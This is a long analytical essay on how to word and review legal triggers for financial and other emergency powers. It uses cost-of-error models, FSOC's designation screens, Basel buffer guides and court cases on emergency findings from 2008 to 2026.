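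Predictability can do harm in an emergency trigger, though. Investors who watched money market funds approach the 30 per cent threshold knew the rule and withdrew their money because of it. The working days matter much less in an emergency than in ordinary regulation because a wrong decision can cost billions, so the drafter has to estimate the cost of mistakes.

### Pricing the two mistakes

Let F be the harm from a false declaration. Let M be the harm from a missed emergency, meaning how much worse off the country is than if officials had declared in time. Officials look at the evidence and judge that the emergency is real with probability p.

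- If they declare, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average cost is (1 − p)F.
- If they do nothing, they are wrong with probability p, so the average cost is pM.

Declaring is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(F + M) > F, so officials should declare when

p > F/(F + M).

If a false alarm and a missed emergency would do equal harm, officials should declare only when an emergency is more likely than not. If a missed emergency would do 20 times as much harm, they should declare once the probability of an emergency reaches 1/21, or just under 5 per cent.

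A drafter who writes that harm must be "likely" in effect treats M and F as about equal, probably without meaning to. If missed emergencies are far worse than false alarms, "could" or "a substantial risk of" is a better test. Officials who have to show that harm "would" follow will either wait too long or claim more certainty than they have.

The formula gives a rough check on March 2023. Suppose F was the $16.7 billion cost of protecting uninsured depositors. An official who saw a 10 per cent chance of a wider panic should then have declared an emergency only if failing to declare before a panic would have cost more than nine times F, or about $150 billion. At a 50 per cent chance, the threshold falls to $16.7 billion. The true F was higher, because $16.7 billion leaves out the cost of making large depositors less careful.

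Nobody can measure p over a weekend, and M is not much easier to measure. M also depends on how well the power works. If a loan would prevent only half the damage, M is half as large. Still, two people who disagree about a declaration can use the formula to find out whether they disagree about the danger or about the harm a mistake would do.

Officials may also weigh missed emergencies and false declarations differently from the public. A missed emergency is easier to see afterwards than a false declaration, so an official who cares about blame will tend to declare too readily. When the decision is whether to close a firm, fear of blame can instead make officials wait too long, as it did with the insolvent lenders of the 1980s.

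### A worked example

A trigger has to work over many alarms, so the drafter needs to know how often each kind of wording leads officials to miss a real emergency or declare a false one. In an example with invented figures, officials face 100 alarms, of which 10 are real emergencies. With a numerical threshold, they catch 60 per cent of the real emergencies and wrongly declare in 5 per cent of the other 90 cases. With an open-worded standard, they catch 85 per cent and wrongly declare in 15 per cent. A missed emergency does 20 units of harm and a false declaration does 1.

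The threshold leads to 4 missed emergencies and 4.5 false declarations, on average:

(4 × 20) + (4.5 × 1) = 84.5

The standard leads to 1.5 missed emergencies and 13.5 false declarations:

(1.5 × 20) + (13.5 × 1) = 43.5

So the standard costs about half as much, even though officials using it make more mistakes (15 against 8.5 under the threshold). Most of their declarations (13.5 out of 22) are false alarms, so a newspaper that counted only those would conclude that the threshold was much better.

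With these costs, using the threshold is barely better than declaring an emergency at every alarm, which would cost 90. An alarm that officials find to be below the threshold still has a 4.5 per cent chance of being real (4 cases in 89.5). Under the formula, they should declare an emergency once that chance reaches 4.8 per cent, so they are only just right to do nothing.

The result depends on the ratio of M to F. The two triggers cost the same when

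4M + 4.5F = 1.5M + 13.5F,

which simplifies to 2.5M = 9F, or M/F = 3.6. Below that ratio the threshold is cheaper, and above it the standard is. The quality of the number matters just as much. If officials using the threshold caught 80 per cent of real emergencies instead of 60, the break-even ratio would rise to 18, and the standard would be only slightly better at a ratio of 20.

A drafter will never have error rates this precise. Six uses of the systemic risk exception are far too few to estimate them from, and people disagree about which of the six were necessary. The break-even ratio is more useful than the totals because a drafter can apply it with less information. A drafter who is confident that a missed emergency does at least ten times as much harm as a false one can choose open words in this example without knowing whether the true figure is 12 or 50.

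#### Adding delay and abuse

The example assumes that officials act equally fast under both triggers. Suppose instead that officials using the threshold act at once, while those using the standard deliberate as the damage grows. Without any delay, the standard has an advantage of 41 (84.5 minus 43.5), and officials using it catch 8.5 emergencies. Delay would have to add about 4.8 to the damage in each of them, nearly a quarter of M, to cancel that advantage. It could do so in a run that empties a bank in a day. But a threshold can also be the slower trigger, as the capital ratios were in 2023.

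Abuse means officials declaring an emergency they know doesn't exist in order to get the power. If each false declaration counts as a loss of 1, 41 extra ones would cancel the standard's advantage. Officials would then be declaring emergencies in about 61 per cent of non-emergencies, up from 15 per cent.

That margin shrinks quickly as M/F falls. The number of extra false declarations that cancels the advantage is 2.5 times M/F, minus 9, which is only 3.5 at a ratio of 5. An abusive declaration may also do much more damage than an honest mistake, particularly if the power lets officials control a company or silence someone. If each abusive declaration did 10 units of harm, about four would cancel the advantage even at the original ratio. Open words therefore suit powers that do limited harm when officials misuse them, such as lending against good collateral at a high interest rate.

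### The case for discretion

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have made the broadest argument for leaving emergencies to officials. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about national security, they argued that judges and legislators should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency because it has more information and can act faster. They extended the argument to finance in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009). After the attacks of September 2001 and again in the autumn of 2008, Congress debated briefly and then gave the executive much of what it had asked for. If legislators will do that anyway, a tight trigger mainly adds delay.

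In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), Posner and Vermeule argued that politics restrains a president more than statutes do, because presidents need voters and other politicians to trust them.

But voters can judge a finding only if they know what it was based on, and the Federal Reserve's minutes list no background papers for some of the largest decisions of 2008. Political restraint also comes late, because by the time voters learn that a rescue was unnecessary, the money has gone out and creditors have learned to expect more rescues. Congress's haste may also be a reason for a tighter trigger, since legislators who write the law in a calm year can bargain over it properly.

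In *Firefighting* (2019), Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, three of the officials who ran the 2008 rescues, argued that the reforms after the crisis had made future crises less likely but had also weakened the government's ability to respond to them. Congress had ended emergency loans to single firms, made it harder for the FDIC to guarantee bank debt, and barred the Treasury from repeating its 2008 guarantee of money market funds. The three officials wanted most of these powers restored.

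All three were defending their own decisions, though that does not make them wrong. A better reply to them is that the Fed responded forcefully in 2020 without lending to single firms. But Congress helped that March by temporarily restoring some of the guarantee powers and providing hundreds of billions of dollars. Both parties could see the pandemic, and nobody blamed the banks for it. Legislators might be much slower to help after a crisis that bankers had caused.

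### The case for commitment

The worked example holds the number of real emergencies at ten, whichever trigger the law uses. Economists who favour commitment reject that assumption because they think the promise of a rescue changes how people behave beforehand, so a flexible trigger can produce more emergencies.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott describe the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people believed it would never build dams there, they would stay away. But they know the government will find it worthwhile to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams.

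Bank creditors are in a similar position. Before a crisis, the government wants them to expect losses so that they lend carefully. Once the crisis comes, rescuing them is often cheaper than letting a panic spread. Creditors can foresee this and therefore lend carelessly. The problem arises even if officials make the best available decision every time, so better information or wiser officials would not solve it. Officials would need some way to limit their own later choices.

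The economist John Taylor, a prominent critic of the 2008 rescues, argued in *Getting Off Track* (2009) that the unpredictable treatment of Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG made the crisis worse. He noted that a common measure of stress in lending between banks rose only moderately just after Lehman failed. It climbed much further after Bernanke and Paulson asked Congress for a rescue fund with few stated rules. The timing fits his argument, but there are other possible explanations. A large money market fund had announced losses on Lehman's debt in the meantime, and investors may have learned from the officials' testimony how bad things were.

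A stronger objection to commitment is that people may not believe it, because Congress can repeal a strict trigger in a few days. Officials held to the ordinary rules for Washington Mutual in September 2008, then recommended an exception for Wachovia three days later. A limit that officials will abandon in the first bad week does little to make creditors careful, and abandoning it may add confusion.

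Commitments work better when they are not too painful to keep. Promises to charge a high interest rate, wipe out shareholders or end a programme on a fixed date are easier to keep than a promise to refuse help altogether. They also reduce the reward for recklessness while leaving officials free to judge whether there is an emergency.

The same reasoning can support a number that forces officials to act, such as the 2 per cent capital threshold for closing banks. Officials were tempted to delay closures, whereas in a panic they are tempted to be too generous. A drafter should work out which temptation officials will face before choosing what to remove from their discretion.

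### Three ways to combine a number with judgment

A drafter does not have to choose only one. In a mixed trigger, the number can have at least three different legal effects.

- **Presumption.** Once the figure crosses the line, the law treats the case as an emergency unless officials give reasons why it is not. The European Union's AI Act uses a presumption of this kind, based on computing power, to classify AI models.
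- **Necessary condition.** Officials cannot declare an emergency until the figure crosses the line, and even then they must judge that there is one.
- **Prompt for review.** Crossing the line obliges officials to consider the case, and perhaps to explain themselves if they do nothing. The FDIC's 2023 rule on unresolved problems at banks works this way.

These differ greatly in which mistake they make more likely. The table extends the invented example to two combinations. In "Both required", the number is a necessary condition. In "Either enough", the number creates a presumption that officials never rebut, and the law also lets them declare an emergency below the line. The calculation assumes that the number's errors are independent of the officials' errors, and F is 1 throughout.

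| Trigger | Missed emergencies | False declarations | Cost if M = 20 | Cost if M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 4 | 4.5 | 84.5 | 8.5 |
| Standard alone | 1.5 | 13.5 | 43.5 | 15 |
| Both required | 4.9 | 0.7 | 98.7 | 5.6 |
| Either enough | 0.6 | 17.3 | 29.3 | 17.9 |

When missing an emergency does much more harm than declaring a false one, requiring both an open-worded finding and a numerical condition is the worst choice, and accepting either is the best. A legislator who adds a numerical condition to an open-worded trigger, thinking it a harmless safeguard, may then more than double the harm. When the two mistakes are equally harmful, requiring both is best and accepting either is worst. When a missed emergency is about four times as harmful as a false one, all four triggers lead to roughly 20 units of harm, so the drafter can choose on other grounds.

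Combining open words with a number probably helps less in practice than in theory, because officials look at the same figures as everyone else. If they worry when the capital ratio is low, they will tend to miss emergencies that the ratio doesn't reveal. A numerical trigger adds most when it measures something officials would otherwise neglect.

A presumption adds only paperwork to the standard if officials rebut it whenever their own judgment disagrees. If they never rebut it, investors will treat the numerical line as the trigger itself and may rush to act before the figure reaches it. A prompt for review gives investors less reason to rush, because reaching the line need not lead to anything beyond the review.

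### The Oversight Council's screen

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) used a numerical threshold to prompt reviews, then dropped it. Its power to put nonbank companies under federal supervision is preventive, and a decision takes months, so its experience is an imperfect guide to emergencies. But its trigger, that a company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States", is similarly open to the wording of emergency triggers.

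In 2012 FSOC introduced a numerical screen. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Final Rule on Designation of Systemically Important Companies* (2012), a company went on to a closer review if it had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed any one of five other lines. InsureReinsure, an insurance law site, lists them:

- $30 billion of credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if the company defaults)
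- $3.5 billion of derivative liabilities
- $20 billion of debt
- assets worth 15 times the company's equity
- debt due within a year equal to 10 per cent of assets

FSOC estimated that fewer than 50 companies met the test, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FSOC Poised to Begin Nonbank SIFI Designations Following Release of Final Rule*. It later designated four companies, though a court overturned the designation of one of them, MetLife. Officials thus used the number to shorten the list with little effort, then did the harder work of judging the companies left on it. Kaplow's cost argument would support much the same division of labour.

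Mondaq's *Systemically Important Nonbank Financial Institutions* explains that FSOC kept the right to review companies below its screening thresholds, partly because some did not publish enough information for anyone to measure them. This closed an obvious loophole, but a company below every threshold still could not be sure it was safe from review. The lawyer Steven Lofchie, commenting in the Center for Financial Stability's *FSOC Issues Staff Guidance Regarding Methodology Determinations for Stage 1 Thresholds*, complained that the process remained discretionary and did not fit a society under "the rule of objective law". He also thought it improper to regulate a company because other people were trading swaps on its debt.

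Many commenters wanted FSOC to raise its dollar thresholds automatically with inflation or economic growth. FSOC refused in its 2012 rule, because automatic increases might produce thresholds that no longer related to danger. It promised to review the thresholds at least every five years. It also decided to apply the screen every quarter and to leave brief or accidental crossings to the next stage of review, where staff could look at the cause.

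#### Removing the numbers

FSOC abolished the screen in December 2019. Its *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2019) said that the screen had "generated confusion among firms and members of the public". The screen also did not fit a new policy of dealing with risky activities across the whole market before considering any single company. The confusion is easy to believe, since being above or below the thresholds did not determine whether a company was dangerous. But FSOC could have addressed the confusion by explaining the screen's purpose more clearly.

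The 2019 guidance replaced the numbers with additional conditions. FSOC had to apply the "severe damage" test, assess how likely a company was to get into trouble, and show that the benefits of designating it justified the costs. FSOC could now review a company only if a majority of its members voted to do so.

In November 2023, under a different administration, FSOC removed these conditions, and its new guidance gave its reason for removing each one (FSOC, 2023). Waiting for other regulators to deal with an activity could delay a response for too long. Crises are too unpredictable for anyone to estimate the costs and benefits reasonably. And an official assessment that a company was likely to get into trouble could start a run on it. That last reason applies to any trigger that makes officials state a probability, since the finding itself may frighten people.

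FSOC did not bring the numbers back, although several commenters had asked for thresholds. Others had proposed a sliding scale, in which a company would need a minimum score before FSOC could treat it as a threat, and a score close to the minimum would require a more thorough review than a high one. The appeal of this mixed trigger is that officials would spend most effort where the number was least informative. In its separate framework for judging risks, FSOC (2023) rejected both ideas, arguing that a number that works for one part of finance may be irrelevant to another. It published sample measures without thresholds.

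One commenter warned that companies would manage their business to look good on those measures. FSOC answered that companies reducing their risks in response would serve its purpose. This is right only if the measure tracks the danger closely. In 2020, fund managers trying to stay above the 30 per cent line improved their measure by selling other assets at poor prices.

FSOC reversed course again on 25 March 2026, when it voted unanimously to propose guidance that, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), would largely bring back the 2019 version. The proposal would restore the words "severe damage", the comparison of costs and benefits, and the assessment of how likely a company is to fail. It would also have FSOC consider whether burdensome regulation might threaten financial stability by holding back economic growth. Some rules that regulators wrote to protect financial stability could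 then count as threats to it, even though Congress has not changed the words "financial stability" in the meantime.

In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), advocacy groups object that the proposal would make risky companies harder to designate. FSOC was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). For FSOC's September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) lists votes only on its budget and minutes.

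#### What happened without a prompt

*Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a committee of inspectors general (CIGFO), found that FSOC's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. FSOC explained that nobody had identified a company for the committee to consider. The auditors accepted this because other committees were watching for risks, and they suggested changing the charter.

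Under the 2012 screen, staff had to check companies against numerical thresholds every quarter, whether or not anyone was worried. After 2019, a review could start only if somebody decided to start one. That is a good argument for a numerical prompt, but the record does not prove it. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that FSOC has designated no company in more than a decade, and the screen was in force for the first five of those years. A prompt can make officials look at a company without making them want to use the power. FSOC's members may also have been right that no company needed designating.

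### The Basel guide for capital buffers

Bank regulators in many countries use a number as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital. In 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published a formula based on the ratio of private credit to GDP. Regulators estimate the ratio's long-run trend and measure how far the current ratio is above it, a difference called the credit gap.

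- If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the guide is zero.
- If it is above 10 points, the guide is 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets.
- In between, the guide rises in a straight line, so a gap of 6 points gives 1.25 per cent.

The committee told regulators to treat the guide as a starting point, use their judgment and explain their decisions. Regulators in the European Union must calculate it every quarter and take it into account. They don't have to follow it, but a regulator who ignores a credit boom has to do so publicly.

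There was reasonable evidence for choosing this measure. Mathias Drehmann, Claudio Borio and Kostas Tsatsaronis compared many indicators across countries in *Anchoring Countercyclical Capital Buffers* (2011) and found that the credit gap gave the best warning of a coming banking crisis. But Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl showed in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011) that later revisions to American estimates of the gap were often as large as the gap itself, mainly because nobody can estimate a trend well at its most recent end. A regulator following the guide mechanically could have raised or lowered banks' capital because of a boom that later disappeared from the data.

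The guide is worst for deciding when to release the buffer so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. In a sudden recession GDP falls faster than outstanding credit, so the ratio of credit to GDP rises, and the formula can produce a higher capital requirement just when banks need to use the capital they have. Drehmann and colleagues had recommended different indicators for the release. The Bank of England cut the British buffer from 1 per cent to zero on 11 March 2020 without waiting for any formula, before most of the economic damage had appeared in official figures.

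## Making a finding that survives a legal challenge

In *Clarity Before Crisis*, Menon (2026) considers what will happen to the phrases "unusual and exigent" and "serious adverse effects" now that American judges no longer defer to regulators' readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court ended that practice, which dated from 1984 and was known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024). Judges must now work out the best reading themselves, so the Federal Reserve and the FDIC can lose a case even if their reading was sensible.

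### Menon's argument

Menon objects to the two phrases because Congress never indicated how unusual the circumstances or how serious the effects must be. Regulators can therefore use the powers in doubtful cases, and Menon cites the government's stake in AIG and the 2023 rescue of depositors at two mid-sized banks. Investors cannot predict the next rescue, and afterwards neither Congress nor a court has anything definite to check the decision against.

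The essay is a reply to Saffarini's *Judicial Review of Emergency Powers in Banking and Financial Regulation* (2025). Saffarini welcomes the end of deference. He thinks regulators have used emergency powers too routinely since 2008, and that banks take more risks when regulators "cry wolf". He argues that regulators will save the powers for real crises if they expect a judge to examine their reasons.

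Menon doubts that judges can do this job. Cash can leave a bank within hours, so a court will usually see the case after the government has acted. Most judges know little about financial markets, and deciding whether effects were "serious" would draw them into an economic argument, possibly during a panic.

Menon worries more about what regulators will do before any case reaches court. Suppose the FDIC's lawyers believe that a guarantee would stop a run but might not survive a challenge, while a weaker measure is clearly legal. Officials may choose the weaker measure because they will be blamed for the turmoil that follows if they choose the guarantee and a court later cancels it.

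The major questions doctrine makes this worse, because under it courts want clear authorisation from Congress before they let an agency decide something of vast economic and political significance. A rescue large enough to stop a panic will nearly always be that significant, even when the emergency is real, and emergency statutes are rarely clear. Menon therefore expects the doctrine to discourage necessary rescues as well as frivolous ones.

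The essay proposes that Congress write "legible" emergency powers, with factual triggers, a fixed set of tools and duties of disclosure. One model is the Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster relief and lists the events that can count as a major disaster, from hurricanes to mudslides. Another is the Defense Production Act. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption and hardship in that market. Congress could similarly list the financial events that count as unusual and exigent, and put the lending procedures in the statute.

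Menon accepts that regulators would be unable to act on an event missing from the list, but thinks legal certainty is worth that loss. Menon also argues that politicians increasingly direct the agencies' experts anyway, and that Congress could hire its own experts if it lacks the expertise to write such a list. Menon adds that states and banks should prepare for a crisis in which federal regulators fail to act, such as through state deposit insurance or agreements between banks to share cash.

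#### Weighing the argument

The two model statutes are less exact than Menon suggests. A hurricane is a major disaster only if the damage is of "sufficient severity and magnitude" to warrant federal help, a phrase as open as "serious adverse effects". The list of catastrophes also contains no disease. In 2020 the president declared the Covid pandemic a major disaster in every state, which he could defend only because the listed events are just examples of a "natural catastrophe". A list of financial emergencies would also need to allow for events it doesn't name. The separate findings in the Defense Production Act are better to copy because they give a judge definite points to check, even though "critical" and "appreciable hardship" are open terms.

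The prediction of paralysis is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Menon's closest support is a study of pandemic rules, which found that courts struck down many of them and that agencies eventually replaced fewer of the rules they lost. Officials blamed the law for their refusal to save Lehman in 2008, when Chevron deference was still in force. Legal doubt can evidently deter officials, or give them an excuse not to act, whatever doctrine the courts follow.

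*Loper Bright* also changed less than the essay implies. Judges still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially. The Supreme Court added that Congress may give an agency discretion, for instance by using the word "reasonable". The judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. "Serious" may well be such a word, but nobody can be sure until a court rules. Scholars are still debating how judges should recognise a grant of discretion that Congress did not spell out. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?* (2026) recommends an article on the problem by Harvard law professor Matthew Stephenson.

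### Meaning, facts and remedy

Someone who challenges an emergency decision can argue that officials misread the trigger, that the facts did not meet it, or that the law did not allow what officials did next. American judges defer to officials mainly on the facts.

| What the court asks | How an American judge usually answers | Example from Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|
| What do the words of the trigger mean? | Decides independently | Does "economic conditions" cover damage to a single industry? |
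| Did the facts meet the trigger? | Accepts a reasonable finding that has evidence behind it | Would uninsured depositors at other banks have run? |
| Was the remedy within the power? | Decides independently | Could the FDIC protect every depositor, however large? |

The outcome of a case can depend on whether the dispute is about a statute's meaning or about the facts. In 2025 President Trump took control of National Guard troops in California under a statute that applies when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that disapproves of the ruling, reports that a federal appeals court held that his assessment of the facts deserved a high degree of deference. That December, in a dispute from Illinois, the Supreme Court provisionally read "regular forces" in the same statute as the regular military, not civilian law enforcement.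 On that reading, the president's account of immigration officers' difficulties could not meet the trigger, however much the judges deferred to it.

### When the emergency is real but the remedy is not allowed

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued the United States over the stake that the government took in return for the Fed's September 2008 loan. Starr did not dispute that there was an emergency. In 2015, Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims held that Section 13(3) let the Fed charge interest but not take ownership of the borrower. He awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless.

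An appeals court threw out the ruling of illegality in 2017. It held that any such claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders, and did not decide whether the Fed could legally take the stake. Menon cites only an early ruling from 2012, so the essay makes the law look more settled than it is. The risk to officials in *Starr* came from a condition they had attached to the loan, which better evidence of an emergency would not have helped them defend.

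The Supreme Court also decided the biggest emergency case of 2026, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, on the remedy. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and over trade deficits that he called "large and persistent", and imposed tariffs on most of the world. On 20 February, six justices held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, because its power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them.

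The justices therefore never had to decide whether a persistent trade deficit can be an unusual threat. Chief Justice Roberts mentioned the government's argument that no court could review the declaration of emergency, but he did not rule on it. In the same part of his opinion he refused to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine, but only two other justices joined that part. The other three in the majority reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Menon's fear about the doctrine thus has some support on the Court, but not from a majority in this case. That fear is also less relevant to an ordinary emergency loan, which Section 13(3) expressly allows, than to unusual conditions attached to one.

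In *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, a summary of her longer paper, Chachko writes that courts used to side with the executive in most emergency cases. She thinks they became more sceptical as presidents began using emergency statutes for domestic policy, against American companies that could afford good lawyers. She proposes a test called authority-matching, under which a court presumes that a broad emergency statute does not grant a power that Congress normally controls through a narrower one. Tariffs are an example, because other statutes allow them with caps, time limits and investigations. An official who expects this argument should explain in the finding why the narrower statute does not cover the case.

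### When the words do not fit

Hours after losing in the Supreme Court, the president announced a 10 per cent tariff under a different law. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs of up to 15 per cent for up to 150 days in response to "large and serious United States balance-of-payments deficits". Kelley Drye's *Court of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026) reports that 24 states and two importers sued, this time disputing that the trigger had been met.

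On 7 May the trade court ruled for them by two votes to one. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Court Rules Against Section 122 Tariffs*, the majority accepted everything in the president's proclamation as true. He had identified a large trade deficit, a current account deficit and other imbalances. But the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that "balance-of-payments deficits" was a technical term for particular measures that economists used in 1974. The president had cited other measures, so his finding did not meet the trigger even if every figure was right.

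The dissenting judge would have allowed modern economic indicators, according to HSF Kramer's *Tariff alert CIT invalidates global Section 122 tariffs in major decision*. That view has some appeal, because a trigger tied to the statistics of 1974 becomes harder to use as economists change what they measure. The majority did not cancel the tariffs for everyone, and the government appealed the next day. Drafters can still learn from the case that a technical term is easier for a court to enforce than "serious", but can exclude a later problem that Congress would have wanted to cover.

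The Credit Suisse bondholders won on similar grounds. The open-worded trigger in their contracts applied to public support only if the support improved the bank's capital. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements in March 2023, and the help it received was mainly access to cash. In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court therefore held that the trigger was not met, though few people doubted that the bank was failing.

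The court also held that the government's emergency decree was not a sufficient legal basis for taking the bondholders' property. It revoked the regulator's order but postponed deciding whether the bondholders would get their money back. The regulator and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court.

### Criteria that help and criteria that hurt

Agencies often publish guidance on how they will apply open words, and a court may hold them to it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated the insurer MetLife for federal supervision in December 2014, on the ground that its distress could threaten financial stability. The Council's 2012 guidance listed six groups of factors, three of which, including a company's debts and its access to cash, were for judging how vulnerable the company was to distress. For MetLife, the Council assumed distress and considered only the consequences.

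The Council argued that the statute did not require it to assess vulnerability. In March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, rejected this argument because an agency that changes its approach must acknowledge the change and give reasons, and the Council denied that it had changed anything. The guidance also defined a threat as one that could significantly damage the broader economy, but the Council had not estimated the losses that MetLife's distress would cause. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

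She found that the Council had not done the analysis it had promised, not that MetLife was safe. Menon reports the points about cost and vulnerability but omits the one about the guidance, which is the most useful for anyone writing a finding. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

An agency can guard against this problem by explaining in its guidance how officials may depart from it in a crisis. This is better than publishing no guidance, which would leave firms knowing less about what to expect and give judges less reason to trust the agency. The Council has rewritten its guidance repeatedly since the case, and each version changes the test a future challenger can hold it to.

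In Europe, by contrast, an emergency power survived a legal challenge because of a list of criteria. Since 2012 the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, has been able to restrict short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul this power in case C-270/12. It argued that judging a threat to financial stability involved wide discretion over policy, which a principle from 1958 bars EU institutions from giving to an agency.

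The court rejected the challenge in January 2014, because the agency could act only under several conditions:

- There is a threat to the orderly functioning of markets or to the stability of the financial system.
- The threat has effects across borders.
- National regulators have not dealt with it adequately.
- The agency has considered whether the measure would significantly reduce the threat and whether it would do disproportionate harm to markets.

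The agency also had to consult other bodies and review each measure at least every three months. The court described the power as "precisely delineated", although none of these conditions sets a threshold for how severe the threat must be. The United Kingdom was challenging the law itself, so the judges did not have to decide whether any particular finding was correct. The criteria that protected the law would also give a trader specific grounds for challenging a finding, but this is a fair trade-off for officials because they can prepare for those challenges.

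### Emergencies that keep going

An emergency finding can become harder to defend the longer the emergency lasts, as the US Department of Energy discovered. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a power plant to run when he "determines that an emergency exists". In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Secretary ordered it to stay open for 90 days because the region might run short of electricity that summer.

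He then kept renewing the order. *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) reports that the second order, in August, cited the growth of data centres for AI and predicted that the emergency would probably continue for years. Such forecasts may be good evidence that the region needs more power plants, but they make the situation look more like a planning problem, which the plant's owner, state regulators and the grid operator would normally handle. The first order alone cost a net $53 million.

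The wording of the August finding did not help much either. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) quotes it as citing "a shortage of electric energy, a shortage of facilities" for generating it, "and other causes", phrases taken almost directly from the statute. A finding that repeats the statute's trigger leaves the court only the evidence elsewhere in the order to review, and "other causes" is too vague for anyone to rebut.

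Michigan and several public interest groups challenged the first order in a federal appeals court. At the hearing on 15 May 2026, the judges asked both sides how to define an energy emergency, according to S&P Global. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Debate Energy Emergency Keeping Coal Plants Open* (2026) reports that they also asked whether a future shortage could count as an emergency if officials had to act now to prevent it. Four days later the department issued its fifth order for the plant, which the Michigan Attorney General (2026) also challenged. The department's difficulty is the word "exists". A trigger worded "exists or is likely to arise within 90 days" would have settled the judges' question about future shortages.

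#### An emergency without a definition

The president had also declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, but Kranz points out that a declaration is neither necessary nor sufficient for an order under Section 202(c). The president made the declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which does not define "national emergency", require him to make particular findings or provide for judicial review. Yet according to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025), a declaration gives the president access to powers in 137 other provisions, including powers to take over communications facilities and freeze Americans' assets.

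Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by its own vote. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot use such votes to bypass the president's veto, so Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it by publishing a notice. The longest-running emergency, over Iran, has lasted 47 years.

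Because there is no definition of "emergency" to apply, challengers mostly attack what the president does under the other statutes, many of which have their own conditions. This is one reason *Learning Resources* was about the word "regulate". A president can therefore declare an emergency with little legal risk and still lose every case about using the powers.

### How far to let courts look

Congress took a different approach in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, limiting review to the parts of the trigger that a court can check quickly. If a failing company does not consent to a receivership, the Treasury Secretary must ask a federal court in Washington for an order. The hearing is secret, and the judge may review only the findings on default and on the company's legal status. The judge may reject those findings only if they were "arbitrary and capricious", meaning unreasonable. If the judge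 does not rule within 24 hours, the Secretary gets the order automatically. The company can appeal only on the same two points, and no court can suspend the receivership during the appeal.

Congress thus protected the open-worded finding of "serious adverse effects" from review and left two more factual findings open to it. That division makes sense in a crisis, because a judge can compare a company's debts with its assets in a day but cannot predict a panic. It disadvantages shareholders and creditors of a company whose failure would have harmed nobody else, since they cannot make that argument in court. The Act gives creditors some protection by entitling them to at least what they would have received in an ordinary liquidation. Anyone writing a review clause for an AI bill will also have to choose which findings courts can review.

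Section 13(3) and the systemic risk exception have no special procedure like this, but officials who use them have been fairly safe from lawsuits because a rescue mostly helps the people it affects most directly. Depositors who get their money back have no reason to sue, and taxpayers generally cannot sue just because they dislike how the government spends money. The most likely challengers are people who lose something identifiable, such as AIG's shareholders or the banks that must pay for protecting another bank's depositors. An emergency power that lets officials shut down a business would create such challengers every time it was used.

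#### Time limits and closer review

The law professor Ilya Somin argues for much tighter control over presidential emergencies in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) summarizes the main proposals, which he developed with the legal scholar Joshua Braver. A declaration under the National Emergencies Act would lapse after 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session, unless Congress passed a law to continue it. Actions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would lapse after 30 or 60 days. Courts could also examine whether there really was an "unusual and extraordinary threat", a question the Supreme Court did not reach in February.

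Braver and Somin argue in a forthcoming chapter that reform needs both new legislation and review without deference, according to its abstract (Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch shares their concern, and complained in a speech of a situation in which "everything is an emergency" (Somin, *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers*, 2026).

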